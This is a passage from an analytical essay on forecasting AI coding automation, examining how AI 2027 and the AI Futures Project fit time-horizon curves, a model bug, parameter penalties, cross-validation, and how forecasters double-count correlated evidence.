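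titotal found infinite horizons implausible, since a person given an absurdly long time could accomplish a great deal. The original write-up had doubts too. AIs have to pass a fixed success rate, and success tends to fall as tasks get longer, for people as well as AIs. Lifland later tried to answer this by imagining human coders sped up a hundredfold. If a coder has even a 2% chance of finishing a task in the time allowed, a hundred independent attempts give an 87% chance that at least one succeeds, which is above the 80% bar. That works only if the coder can recognise the successful attempt, and if the chance doesn't keep shrinking towards zero as tasks get longer.

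The other argument is that later doublings should come more easily because they depend on more general skills. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes specialised knowledge, which differs from field to field, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes planning, splitting up the work and noticing mistakes, which are much the same whatever the project. An AI that improves at these should improve on all long tasks together.

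Both arguments are reasonable, but they suggest only that the curve bends upwards somewhere. The model needed it to bend between 15 minutes and a few months, with each doubling 10% easier than the last. Lifland's intuition was that the effect becomes substantial at horizons of weeks to months. He checked the formula by estimating how hard the doublings at different horizons would be without knowing what his answers implied for *a*, which is a good way to stop the output influencing the input. The formula turned out to be too aggressive at short horizons compared with long ones, but he kept it after trying other functions and finding none that was better and equally simple.

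Under the same formula, the horizon grows from 1,000 work-years to 10,000 in about five weeks. Their critic asked what could change at an AI company in five weeks to cause that, since the model accounts separately for AI speeding up research. The critic suspected that the model was counting one speed-up twice. The skills argument partly answers the question, since an AI that can manage a 1,000-work-year project may have little left to learn for a 10,000-work-year one. But nobody has data on tasks close to that long.

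On the nanosecond problem, the authors said that anyone who lowers H0 should also lengthen T0. They thought that how easy a doubling is depends on how capable the AI is, so a curve that starts lower should double more slowly at first and reach a doubling time of 4.5 months by the time it gets to 15 minutes. With a 15-nanosecond start, the first doubling then takes about 16 years, and the date when the curve reaches infinity moves more than 150 years later.

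That deals with the absurd case but complicates the ordinary one. Suppose the true horizon in early 2025, H0, was 7.5 minutes instead of 15. A forecaster who keeps the doubling time, T0, at 4.5 months because it matches recent data still has the horizon becoming infinite at 45 months. One who follows the paper's rule lengthens T0 to 5 months and gets 50 months. H0, T0 and a therefore depend on one another, and a simulation that draws T0 at random while holding the other two fixed ignores this.

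### The bug and the backcast

The poor backcast came largely from a bug. The model uses a multiplier for how much AI speeds up research. In Lifland's version, it was about 1.1 at the start and 8.5 for a superhuman coder. The code interpolated the multiplier itself on a logarithmic scale, so halfway to the superhuman coder it was √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87. The mistake exaggerated future speed-ups. When the model was run backwards, the mistake also pushed the multiplier below 1, which would mean that early AI tools slowed researchers down.

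With the bug fixed, the superexponential fitted METR's past results much better. The exponential did worse on the three earliest points but better from 2024 onwards. The authors admitted that the good fit was partly luck, because they hadn't run a backcast before publishing, and said they would have found the bug if they had.

This makes the new fit slightly better evidence, since nobody had adjusted the value of a to match the early data. But people look harder for bugs when a result embarrasses them. If the backcast had happened to look good, the same mistake might have stayed in place, and the exponential had looked better with the bug than without it. The correction is convincing because it is justified independently of the fit, since a multiplier below 1 contradicts the definition of the multiplier.

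The correction alone moved Lifland's median nine months later. All the fixes prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, plus a few of the authors' own, moved it from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The authors considered revisions of this size normal in a young field and denied that the model was bad. They reasonably noted that 30% is still a lot. But a reader in April 2025 could not have known that an afternoon's check against old data would move the median by nine months.

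The best-known picture of the curve, the graph on AI 2027's website, had a separate mistake. It listed each doubling as 15% easier, when the model used 10%, and titotal found that the line on it didn't come from the model at all. Lifland confirmed that the line was meant only as a rough illustration. The authors later discovered that their code had applied the 15% to doublings of the logarithm of the horizon. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, another of the scenario's authors, had cited new METR results near the line as mild support for the forecast. The authors replied that the real model predicted lower horizons for 2025 than the graph did, so the results would have looked even better beside it. That may be so, but the results couldn't test the model by falling near a line it hadn't produced.

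### Penalties for extra parameters

titotal counted six parameters in a simplified version of the superexponential model with research speed-ups, nine in the full version, and about five more in the authors' preferred model. AIC and BIC, the criteria that Epoch AI used to test for a break in its index, put a price on each parameter.

On 11 points, moving from a two-parameter exponential to a three-parameter curve has to cut the squared error by 17% to pay for itself on AIC and by 20% on BIC. Those prices are too low for so little data. The usual correction for small samples is

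AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

where n is the number of points and k the number of fitted parameters, including one for the size of the scatter. The third parameter must now cut the error by 38%. A curve with six parameters must cut it by 98%. With nine, k is 10, the denominator is zero and the correction has no value, which is a fair summary of what 11 points can say about a nine-parameter curve.

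Penalties for extra parameters, such as AIC, can't choose between titotal's two curves, because both have three parameters and fit equally well. They also count only parameters that are fitted to data. AI 2027 sets most of its parameters by judgement, so AIC would barely penalise it. Such a model can't overfit in the usual sense, but it also gets no support from the data, and its forecast is only as good as the judgements. The safeguard is to give those parameters wide distributions. Fixing *a* at exactly 10% allowed for no uncertainty in it, and the May 2025 version of the model corrected this by replacing the fixed value with a range.

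### Cross-validation

A forecaster can use cross-validation to measure directly whether complexity helps, instead of penalizing it. A curve that has matched noise in the points it was fitted to will tend to miss the points held back.

Testing curves on data left out of the fit can show whether an extra parameter improves predictions, without anyone having to choose a penalty for it. The earlier overfitting example had four noisy measurements of 0, 2.3, 3.8 and 6.2 doublings in successive years, when the true trend was a steady two doublings a year. We can leave out each measurement in turn and fit a straight line and a quadratic, which has one more coefficient, to the other three. The quadratic always fits those three exactly, but the line predicts the omitted measurements better, with a root-mean-square error of 0.33 doublings compared with 1.27 for the quadratic.

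The method tests only how well a curve predicts the kind of data that were hidden. Hiding points from the middle of a series shows which curve fills gaps well, but a forecaster wants to know which curve continues best beyond the last point. Two curves can agree in every gap and still diverge afterwards.

### Sigmoids fitted to METR's data

Growth may also slow down, and a sigmoid, or logistic curve, allows for this. It rises almost exponentially at first, is steepest at its inflection point, and then levels off towards a ceiling. METR declined to use one for its trend because the data hardly constrained the ceiling.

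AI 2027 fitted a logistic curve to scores on RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of AI research tasks, to forecast when AIs would reach 1.5, its estimate of the best human performance. titotal found that when the ceiling was fitted to the data, it came out close to the scores AIs already had, so the curve never reached 1.5. AI 2027 had instead assumed a ceiling of 2.0 and tested values from 1.75 to 2.25. All of those are above 1.5, and with a ceiling of 1.4 the curve would again never have reached it. The AI 2027 team replied that the free fit levelled off at about 0.5, when the benchmark's reference solutions score 1.0, so it made no sense to give it any weight. That seems right, and a parameter chosen by judgement is better than a fitted one here, but it also means that the most important number in the curve came from outside the data.

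*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) challenges exponential growth most directly. It fits a sigmoid to the time horizons of 15 record-setting AIs, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and puts the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

Penalising the sigmoid for its extra parameter wouldn't change the result, since its better fit is worth 38 points on AIC and the penalty is two. The problem is that the two curves were fitted to minimise different errors. METR's line minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so predicting half a model's true horizon counts equally whether that horizon is four seconds or four hours. The sigmoid minimises errors in the horizon itself, and the comparison was scored on those errors. On that scale, the sigmoid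 can be very wrong about the early years with little effect on its score. Giving GPT-2 a horizon of five minutes instead of a few seconds adds no more error than a 3% miss on a model with a horizon of 160 minutes.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the different loss functions make the comparison unfair, and that their more elaborate models' extra parameters make it "not rigorous". One of their results shows how little these scores mean. They tried an exponential version of a model that separates basic ability from reasoning. METR's curve is a special case of this model, with the reasoning part set to nearly zero, so the larger model's lowest possible error can't be higher than METR's. Yet its reported error was 2,875, more than eight times METR's, because they had fitted it to results on individual tasks and not to the horizons.

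The argument behind that two-part model is better than its numbers. In the model, an AI's horizon is the product of its basic ability and a boost from reasoning, each of which follows its own sigmoid. As one levels off, growth in the other keeps the product rising roughly exponentially, until both have leveled off. On this view, extending METR's line means betting that somebody will find another source of improvement before that happens. Basic ability is estimated to have passed its inflection in November 2024, and reasoning was projected to do so in June 2026.

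The single sigmoid has already failed. A sigmoid is halfway to its ceiling at its inflection, which this one placed around June 2025. The best AIs at that time had horizons between those of o3 (121 minutes) and GPT-5 (214 minutes) on METR's newer tasks, so the ceiling should be at most about seven hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month as the paper, measured about 12 hours, and slightly over seven even without METR's public tasks. The two-part model stays close to METR's projection until July 2026, and at the end of that summer METR's tracker had added no models since May, so the published horizons don't cover the period in which the model and the projection differ. Ge and colleagues presented both the single sigmoid and the two-part model as plausible alternatives to an exponential, not as forecasts to rely on.

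### When held-out data can't separate the curves

A fairer comparison would fit every shape the same way and score them all on data held back from the fitting. Jonas Moss did roughly this in February 2026, using METR's results on individual tasks. He used a model from educational testing that estimates an ability for each AI and a difficulty for each task, and let ability follow one of four paths over time. One path corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon, two to superexponential growth, and the last to a levelling off.

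All four shapes predicted about equally well. Their leave-one-out cross-validation scores differed by at most about six points, and their Brier scores were all 0.067. (A Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure.) Kwa suspected that METR's older results, which Moss had left out, would rule out some of the shapes. When Moss added those results, the leave-one-out scores moved closer together, to within about three points.

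This tie is real, but it is partly a result of how the test works. Scores of this kind usually come from hiding one result at a time and predicting it. An AI's other results already show how able it is, so the path over time adds little to the prediction. Hiding every result from the newest AIs would test the path harder, though with so few AIs that might well end in a tie too.

Moss concluded that a forecaster's prior decides between the shapes, and his results show that the most important part of that prior is whether growth levels off. If an Automated Coder needs an 80% horizon of 125 years, Lifland's median in a later model, then splitting one's belief equally between the two superexponential paths gives an average date of June 2030 or April 2031, depending on how one defines 80% success. The exponential path adds only about 1.7 years, although whether growth bends upwards took up most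 of the argument about AI 2027. On the path that levels off, the horizon almost never reaches even one month. A forecaster should therefore put a separate probability on a ceiling before refining the shape of the rest.

### Where held-out data could decide

Cross-validation has been more useful one step earlier, in turning task results into horizons. In October 2026 Drew Nguyen and William Fithian published *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, which compares four ways of doing this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and tested each method's predictions on a group that had not been used to fit it. Keeping families together matters because a method fitted to one version of a task has an unfair advantage in predicting results on another. They used four scores with three ways of weighting the tasks, so that no method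 could come out ahead just because the chosen metric happened to favor it.

METR's original method gives each AI its own two-parameter logistic curve, for 52 parameters in all. A version in which all the AIs share one slope has 27 parameters, and it predicted better on 11 of the 12 measures. Nguyen and Fithian then made a different part of the model more flexible. Instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, they used a smooth curve that is the same for every AI. Both versions of their model predicted better than the shared-slope method on all 12 measures.

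METR had earlier tried a separate bending curve for each AI, without success. Removing 25 slopes helped, and so did adding a few coefficients estimated from all the AIs' results together. Counting parameters would not have predicted which of these changes helped.

The fitted difficulty curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning AIs find tasks in that range about equally hard. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* doesn't test the growth curve, because its models don't use release dates, and it doesn't dispute the exponential trend. But it clarifies AI 2027's claim that growth will be superexponential. If an AI's ability rises steadily, its horizon grows faster where the difficulty curve is flat and slower where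 it is steep. Apart from the effect of AI speeding up research, the claim therefore amounts to saying that difficulty flattens out for very long tasks.

The skills argument predicts that difficulty will level off among tasks of weeks or months. METR's longest tasks take about 30 hours, so nobody can check this yet. The existing data have a flat stretch, which shows that difficulty can level off, but it occurs at shorter tasks than the argument predicts, and difficulty rises again after it. A formula in which every doubling is easier than the last can't produce that pattern.

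### Thirty-three parameters or eight

The AI Futures Model, which replaced AI 2027's timelines model in December 2025, keeps the superexponential but makes it depend on effective compute instead of time. Each doubling of the horizon takes d times as many orders of magnitude of growth in effective compute as the last, so d corresponds to 1 − a. Lifland's median for d was 0.92, and he ruled out values like 0.7 because they backcast poorly and seemed too aggressive. The AI Futures Project said its improvements to the whole model moved its median for full coding automation by roughly three to five years, mainly through better modelling of how AI automates AI research.

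The new model has 33 parameters. Kwa had found it very complex when he summarised it, and he used only eight in his alternative for METR. He granted that a detailed model can be more accurate, but thought it more likely to overfit and more sensitive to its assumptions. His main example was the parameter d, which accounts for the range of Automated Coder dates from 2028 to 2049. He doubted that anyone could determine its value, because the time horizon is too poorly defined.

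His model drops the time horizon altogether. The fraction f of AI research tasks that AI can automate follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of effective compute:

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

C is compute, S is software efficiency, E is the effective compute at which AI automates half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation spreads. People do the remaining tasks, so automating a fraction f of tasks makes research labour 1/(1 − f) times as productive, which is twice as productive at 50% automation and 100 times at 99%. The extra labour improves S, which raises f again. With Kwa's settings, the median date for 99% automation is around 2032.

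The model is simple partly because it settles some questions by assumption. Kwa assumes that the horizon doesn't grow superexponentially and that AI never automates everything, and he leaves out the skill of choosing good experiments. He chose these assumptions because they are conservative, and he said so before giving the result. But his range of dates is narrower partly because the model drops d, so the narrower range doesn't show that anyone has learned the value of d.

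The remaining parameters can still be very uncertain. Kwa lets 1/v range from 1.5 to 4.2, so going from 50% to 99% automation takes between about a thousand and about 240 million times more effective compute. At his starting growth rates of 5-fold a year for software and 2.6-fold for compute, that would take 2.7 to 7.5 years, before counting any speed-up from automation. This range of about five years is much smaller than the 21-year difference that d makes, and a reader can find the parameter responsible for it in a minute. That may be the best argument for a small model, especially as Kwa doubts that his can be backtested.

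Kwa wrote in the METR note that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. Lifland welcomed the model but thought it gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040. Kwa agreed that he was less certain overall than the model's output implied.

They disagreed more about whether measuring uplift would work better than measuring time horizons. Kwa argued that uplift is already evidence against the late dates. If AI automated at most 20% of the work at the start of 2025 and 37.5% (an uplift of 1.6) a year later, automation is spreading fast. If it continued along the same logistic curve, it would reach 95% at a time horizon of about 14 years, far below the 125 years in Lifland's median.

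Lifland replied that there was too little evidence about current uplift, or about whether automation follows a logistic curve, to expect much tighter forecasts. He added that the 1.6, which Kwa had taken from the AI Futures Project's website, was out of date and should have been 1.8. Using 1.8 in Kwa's calculation lowers the required horizon from 14 years to about 13 months. This strengthens Kwa's case against late dates, but it also supports Lifland's point, because neither figure was measured and replacing one with the other changed the required horizon by a factor of nearly 13.

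## Keeping one piece of evidence from counting twice

In a model with many parameters, a single observation can affect the forecast in many ways. A strong result from a new AI can lead the forecaster to raise the starting level, shorten the doubling time, lower the threshold and give more weight to a steeper curve, each of which brings the predicted date nearer. Several of these changes may be justified at once, but the forecaster double-counts the result if they treat each change as if it rested on independent evidence.

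Suppose a forecaster puts the odds of an Automated Coder by the end of 2028 at 1:4, or 20%. A new AI then does something three times as likely if the milestone will arrive by that date as if it won't. The forecaster multiplies the odds by this likelihood ratio and gets 3:4, or 43%. If the forecaster later reads an enthusiastic review of the same AI and multiplies by three again, the odds become 9:4, or 69%, even though the review contained nothing new.

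The correct rule for two pieces of evidence, E1 and E2, is

posterior odds = prior odds × LR(E1) × LR(E2 | E1)

LR stands for likelihood ratio, and the last term is the ratio for E2 once E1 is known. It is 1 for a review that only repeats the result, and it could be the full 3 for an unrelated test. Most evidence about AI is somewhere in between. If the AI also does well on a similar test, and that result has a ratio of 1.3 given the first, the probability rises from 43% to 49%.

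The "double-counting" that Steele and Werndl defended in climate science is different, because their calculation multiplies in each observation only once.

### One speed-up and two explanations

In 2025, Peter Johnson criticized the AI 2027 team's timelines model for double-counting. The model sped up progress in two ways. Its superexponential curve made each doubling of the time horizon quicker than the last, and a separate multiplier made research go faster as AI took over more of the work. METR's horizons had recently been growing faster than their long-run trend, but Johnson told Lifland in an online exchange that he couldn't see how anyone could defend both terms on such slight evidence of a speed-up.

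Lifland replied that the two were clearly separate dynamics. He argued that the horizon trend could bend upwards even if AI never sped up research, and that AI could speed up research even if the underlying trend were exponential. He added that there was already some empirical evidence for the bend. Johnson answered that if AI was already speeding up research, as the model assumed, that would explain METR's faster trend without an upward bend in the underlying trend. He also read Epoch AI's data as showing that research's share of overall progress had fallen. They later discussed it and, by Lifland's account, did not agree on everything.

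Lifland was right that a model can contain both mechanisms without counting anything twice, but Johnson's point was about the evidence. AI 2027 used a doubling time of 4.5 months when the long-run figure was seven months, so growth had sped up by 56%. AI's help with research might explain all of that, the shape of the curve might, or each might explain a factor of 1.25. A forecaster who fits each to the full 56% gets a model in which growth has sped up 2.4-fold, because the two effects multiply.

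How much the research multiplier could explain depends on the version of the model. In the published code, the multiplier rose from 0.6 in 2022 to about 1.1 at the start of the forecast, an increase of more than 80% in about three years. Research drives only part of AI progress, but an increase that large would still account for much of the 56%, so Johnson's objection is strong against this version. However, the low figure for 2022 came from the interpolation bug. In the AI 2027 team's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025), six people's estimates combine to a multiplier of 1.09 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model in METR's data when AI 2027 came out. The objection is much weaker against the version the team intended, because AI's help explains at most a small part of the speed-up.

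The *Response* also treats new METR results as evidence mostly about the speed of doubling, and rests the superexponential mainly on conceptual arguments. This uses the evidence in only one place in the model, which is a good answer to Johnson. The change should also have lowered the weight on the superexponential before the conceptual arguments raised it again. If METR's speed-up had doubled the odds of a superexponential on the way to Lifland's original 45%, removing that effect would leave 29%. The forecasters later favoured a weight above 45%, but because the original 45% was a single number, a reader can't tell whether they removed the old evidence before adding the new arguments.

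The two mechanisms are easier to separate if the curve is a function of effective compute. The bend then changes how the horizon depends on effective compute, while AI's help with research makes effective compute grow faster. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 model treats the Epoch Capabilities Index as a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute. On Epoch AI's figures, growth in that index rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year in 2024, which is more than enough to explain a 56% speed-up in the horizon with no bend in the curve. The arrival of reasoning models could also have produced that jump, so it doesn't show that AI was helping researchers that much. Still, a forecaster can count the speed-up in METR's data as support for the bend only after subtracting what faster growth in effective compute explains.

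### A speed-up hidden in the calibration

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project corrected a mistake of this kind in its own code. Its model forecasts the horizon using an estimate of how much the horizon grows for a given increase in effective compute. The project had calibrated this estimate on an imaginary history in which humans did all the research, because that was easier to simulate. But the horizons METR measures come from the real world, where AI already helps with research. The model then applied the estimate to a future that included AI's help, so it counted that help twice.

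Suppose the horizon doubles three times a year while effective compute grows by 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, and that without AI's help compute would grow by only one. The correct ratio is 3/1.2, or 2.5 doublings per order of magnitude. Someone who divides by the growth without AI's help gets 3/1, or three doublings per order of magnitude. Applying that ratio to the actual growth of 1.2 gives a forecast of 3.6 doublings a year. This counts AI's help twice, once in the measured horizons and again in the growth in effective compute. A milestone five doublings away then appears to be 17 months away instead of 20.

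The approximation caused little error while AI's help was negligible. With a 5% speed-up instead of 20%, the same five doublings would come out at 19 months. The project lists the fix among minor code changes, but without it the error would have grown with every improvement in coding tools.

The forecaster can check for this mistake by running the model for the current month. A model calibrated on the current growth rate should return that rate. Here the forecaster puts in three doublings a year and gets 3.6, so the forecaster has counted something twice. Unlike settling the dispute with Johnson, running this test doesn't require agreement about how AI progress works.

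The same update also avoids double-counting when it uses surveys of Anthropic staff. Respondents put their coding uplift at 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and at 4 with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Uplift minus one therefore rose from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings in seven months, or one about every two months. (The surveys aren't quite comparable, because the earlier figure is a median for heavy users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and the later one is a geometric mean.) But Mythos Preview was well above Anthropic's long-term trend in capabilities. To isolate the relationship between capability and uplift, the update estimates when an AI that capable would have arrived if Anthropic had stayed on trend. This stretches the seven months to about a year and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months.

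Kokotajlo expects uplift minus one to grow 19-fold before the Automated Coder. That would take 8.5 months if it doubled every two months and 15 months if it doubled every 3.5. Correcting the doubling time from two months to 3.5 keeps one unusually good AI from counting both as a jump in capability and as a faster trend.

### What Claude Opus 4.6 changed

The April 2026 update is harder to judge. The AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had switched to METR's new task suite and added Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 to the data. Kokotajlo had cut the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also lowered the 80% horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

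The simple exponential formula shows roughly how much difference each of Kokotajlo's changes made. The next table shows how long the best AI would take to reach each threshold, assuming it starts with an 80% horizon of one hour and a work-year is about 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | Three-year horizon required | One-year horizon required |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 69 months | 60 months |
| 4 months | 50 months | 44 months |

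Together the two changes shorten the forecast by 25 months. Lowering the threshold to a third of its earlier value removes log2(3), or about 1.6, doublings, which take about six months at the new pace and nearly nine at the old one. The shorter doubling time accounts for the rest. Kokotajlo's published median moved only about a year and a half, probably because later doublings take less time in his full model.

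Opus 4.6 raised the starting level too. On METR's 50% measure, the record went from 5 hours 20 minutes with Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours. That is 1.2 doublings in about two and a half months, compared with the 0.6 expected at a four-month doubling time. The extra 0.6 doublings bring the milestone forward by a little over two months.

How much Opus 4.6 contributed to the shorter doubling time is less clear. The AI Futures Project gives three reasons for the change but doesn't say how much each contributed. METR's new suite showed a faster trend than the old one, the new AIs had stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024, and the project had analysed the existing data further. The new suite could explain most of the change, since it had already cut METR's doubling time since 2023 from 5.4 months to 4.3 using only AIs released before 2026. If the remaining 0.3 months came from the new AIs, they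 shortened the total time for the 12.6 doublings in the table by about four months.

By this rough accounting, Opus 4.6 and the other new AIs moved the forecast by about a year, half of it through the change in the threshold. Whether Opus 4.6 counted more than once depends on what "impressive" meant.

It could have meant something that METR's measurements don't contain. The threshold depends partly on how horizons on METR's tasks convert to real work at a company. A forecaster learns about that conversion by comparing an AI's measured horizon with what people can do with it. If Opus 4.6, with a 12-hour horizon, did the sort of work that Kokotajlo had expected only from an AI with a 36-hour horizon, he was right to divide the threshold by three. An AI's measured horizon and its usefulness are separate observations.

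But people should be more impressed by an AI with a 12-hour horizon than by one with a five-hour horizon. If that fully explains their reaction, the measured horizon already accounts for it. Opus 4.6 had made more progress than expected, which is no reason to think that less total progress is needed.

A different METR measurement would have affected these two readings in opposite ways. Suppose Opus 4.6 had been just as useful but scored only six hours. The trend would have looked slower, but the case for a lower threshold would have been stronger, because a model with a shorter measured horizon could do the same work. If it had scored 24 hours, the trend would have looked faster and that case would have been weaker. A forecaster who would have cut the threshold further after a higher score is probably counting the score twice.

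Some evidence of usefulness came from outside METR. The update mentions that Claude Code had reached an annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion in early February, nine months after its release. It also gives a little weight to researchers at AI companies who expected automated AI research even sooner than the update forecasts. Those researchers were watching the same coding tools improve, so their opinions overlap with the rest of its evidence, though they may also have seen unreleased systems.

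Lifland had the same evidence, and the update reports no change to his threshold, but his median still moved by about a year and a half. Kokotajlo's lower threshold seems a reasonable response to an AI that was more useful than expected from its score. But a factor of three is a large change to infer from an impression of one AI. Kokotajlo also didn't publish what he had expected from an AI with a 12-hour horizon, so a reader can't separate his surprise at the AI's usefulness from his surprise at its score.

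### Three anchors that agree

By August the AI Futures Project was using three methods to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. One extrapolates the time horizon and another uses the growth of coding uplift. The third fits an exponential curve relating the leading AI company's annualised revenue to the Capabilities Index, then extrapolates it to estimate when revenue will reach the level the project associates with an Automated Coder. Revenue had been growing tenfold for every 15 points on the index.

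Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave "basically the same answer, independently". He had guessed the parameters without working out the dates they implied, and he took the agreement as some reason to be more confident. But estimates calculated separately can still share most of their errors.

The average of n estimates, each with standard error σ and with correlation ρ between the errors of any two, has a standard error of

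SE = σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n)

The correlation ρ is the share of the error variance that all the estimates have in common. If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and the average of three estimates has a standard error of σ/√3, which is 42% smaller than σ, the standard error of one estimate. If ρ is 0.7, the average has a standard error of σ × √0.8, only 11% smaller than σ.

| Correlation of errors | Reduction from three estimates | Reduction from four | Number of independent estimates that three are worth |
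|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 50% | 3 |
| 0.3 | 27% | 31% | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 18% | 21% | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 11% | 12% | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 3% | 4% | 1.1 |

With a correlation of 0.7, even an unlimited number of estimates would reduce the standard error by only 16%. Correlation also weakens the update in the opening example. Three independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise the forecaster's probability from 20% to 87%. If the errors are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.7, three matching results count as 1.25 independent ones and raise the probability to 50%, compared with 43% for a single result.

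Nobody has measured the correlation for these three methods, but it is probably high. Each method produces a requirement for effective compute, and the same model turns all three requirements into dates, using the same assumptions about chip supply, research staff and AI's effect on research. An error in any of these assumptions moves the three dates together, just as the assumed growth in effective compute moved all of Cotra's biological anchors together.

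Much of the data also comes from one company. Anthropic's models had recently held METR's time-horizon record, Anthropic's staff answered the uplift surveys, and Anthropic's revenue growth is the recent example discussed in setting the revenue trend. If some feature of Anthropic's products made them unusually good at measurable coding tasks, it could raise all three indicators without bringing full automation of coding closer by the same amount.

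Kokotajlo is probably the largest common factor, because he chose the horizon, the uplift and the revenue that each correspond to an Automated Coder. He didn't calculate the dates beforehand, so he couldn't adjust the inputs to make them match. But anyone who believes that AI still has most of the way to go will tend to choose a high threshold on every scale. Three thresholds chosen by someone with a consistent picture of the future should give roughly the same date, whether or not that picture is right.

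Such close agreement is itself a sign of shared errors. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's update quotes the results of Kokotajlo's uplift method from the model's website. The median for the Automated Coder was October 2027, with a 10% chance by November 2026 and a 90% chance by May 2031. If the distribution were roughly normal, that 54-month range would imply a standard deviation of about 21 months, though this is only approximate because the distribution is skewed towards later dates. Three independent estimates with errors of that size would typically span about three years. If the three methods give basically the same answer, either each is much more precise than its own range implies or they are mostly making the same errors.

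The agreement is still evidence against errors peculiar to one method, though it can't rule out an error that the methods share. The time-horizon method depends heavily on whether growth is superexponential, while the revenue method depends on profit margins and on how much computing power companies devote to serving customers. If one of these assumptions had badly distorted its method's result, that result would probably have disagreed with the other two.

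Kokotajlo's response was modest. The model combines the three methods as a weighted mixture, so each simulation uses one method and the results go into a common pool. A mixture of three identical distributions is the same distribution, so the methods' agreement doesn't make the combined forecast narrower. Kokotajlo added the extra confidence afterwards, by making his final forecast slightly more confident than the model's. A correlation of 0.7 would justify about that much of an increase, even if "independently" is too strong a word. Brendan Halstead, the project's third forecaster, made his final forecast less confident than the model's. The model gave him a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, and he lowered it to 60% because he thought it was too confident.

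Kokotajlo also cited a fourth method, which compares reality with AI 2027. If progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. He called this another interesting convergence and moved his forecast earlier by a month. But he was the scenario's lead author, and he and his colleagues estimated the pace partly from how much AI speeds up AI software research, which is closely related to coding uplift. The fourth method therefore reuses one of his earlier forecasts and probably some of the same evidence. If the estimates have a correlation of 0.7, averaging three of them gives a standard error 11% lower than a single estimate's, and averaging four gives one 12% lower, so a one-month adjustment was about right.

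### Looking for evidence with different errors

A forecaster who wants to confirm an estimate may do better with a poor measure whose errors are independent of the estimate's than with a good measure that shares them. Suppose the existing estimate has a standard error of 1. Adding an equally precise estimate whose errors have a correlation of 0.7 with the first reduces the standard error by 8%. Adding an independent estimate with a standard error of 1.5 reduces it by 17%, if the forecaster gives the noisier estimate less weight.

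Revenue may be a separate piece of evidence, because some of its errors have nothing to do with METR's tasks or with how engineers judge their own speed. For example, readers of the AI Futures Project's update objected that revenue can rise because of financing deals or wider adoption while capabilities stay the same, and that competition can hold it down while capabilities improve. Those are good reasons to give revenue less weight than uplift.

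Epoch AI has a measure of uplift that doesn't rely on staff surveys. It looked at 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex repository and had language models estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the days on which someone contributed contained more than 24 hours of such work, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built something different. The figures can't be converted directly into an uplift of 2 or 4, but they are a better check on the Anthropic surveys than another survey at Anthropic would be, because they come from a different company and method.

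The same reasoning applies to forecasters. Kokotajlo chose an uplift doubling time of five months, longer than the 3.5 months he got from the surveys, partly in deference to Lifland and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. That is sensible, but readers should not count later agreement between Kokotajlo and Lifland as two independent opinions. One reader complained that there was little to learn from forecasters who failed to convince each other, but there would be even less to learn if they had agreed by copying each other's numbers.

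### Recording where each piece of evidence goes

A forecaster can catch most double-counting by listing each important piece of evidence next to the parameters it has changed. The table below does this for the cases above.

| Evidence | Parameters it affects | What it may overlap with |
|---|---|---|
| METR's new task suite | Current horizon, doubling time | Further analysis of the same AIs |
| Measured horizon of Opus 4.6 | Current horizon, doubling time | Its perceived usefulness |
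| Perceived usefulness of Opus 4.6 | Horizon required | Its measured horizon, Claude Code's revenue |
| Anthropic staff surveys | Current uplift, uplift doubling time | Mythos Preview's jump in capability |
| Revenue of AI companies | Revenue anchor | Perceived usefulness of the same products |
| Growth in effective compute | Dates from all three anchors | AI's help with research |

Using the same evidence to set several parameters isn't necessarily a mistake, but for each one the forecaster should ask what the evidence adds once the other parameters reflect it. Halstead applied this test to the possibility that unreliable or misaligned AIs will hold back automation. He noted that these problems have already reduced the uplift engineers get, so the uplift trend should already include them. An additional delay makes sense only if the problems get worse relative to the AIs' technical skill.

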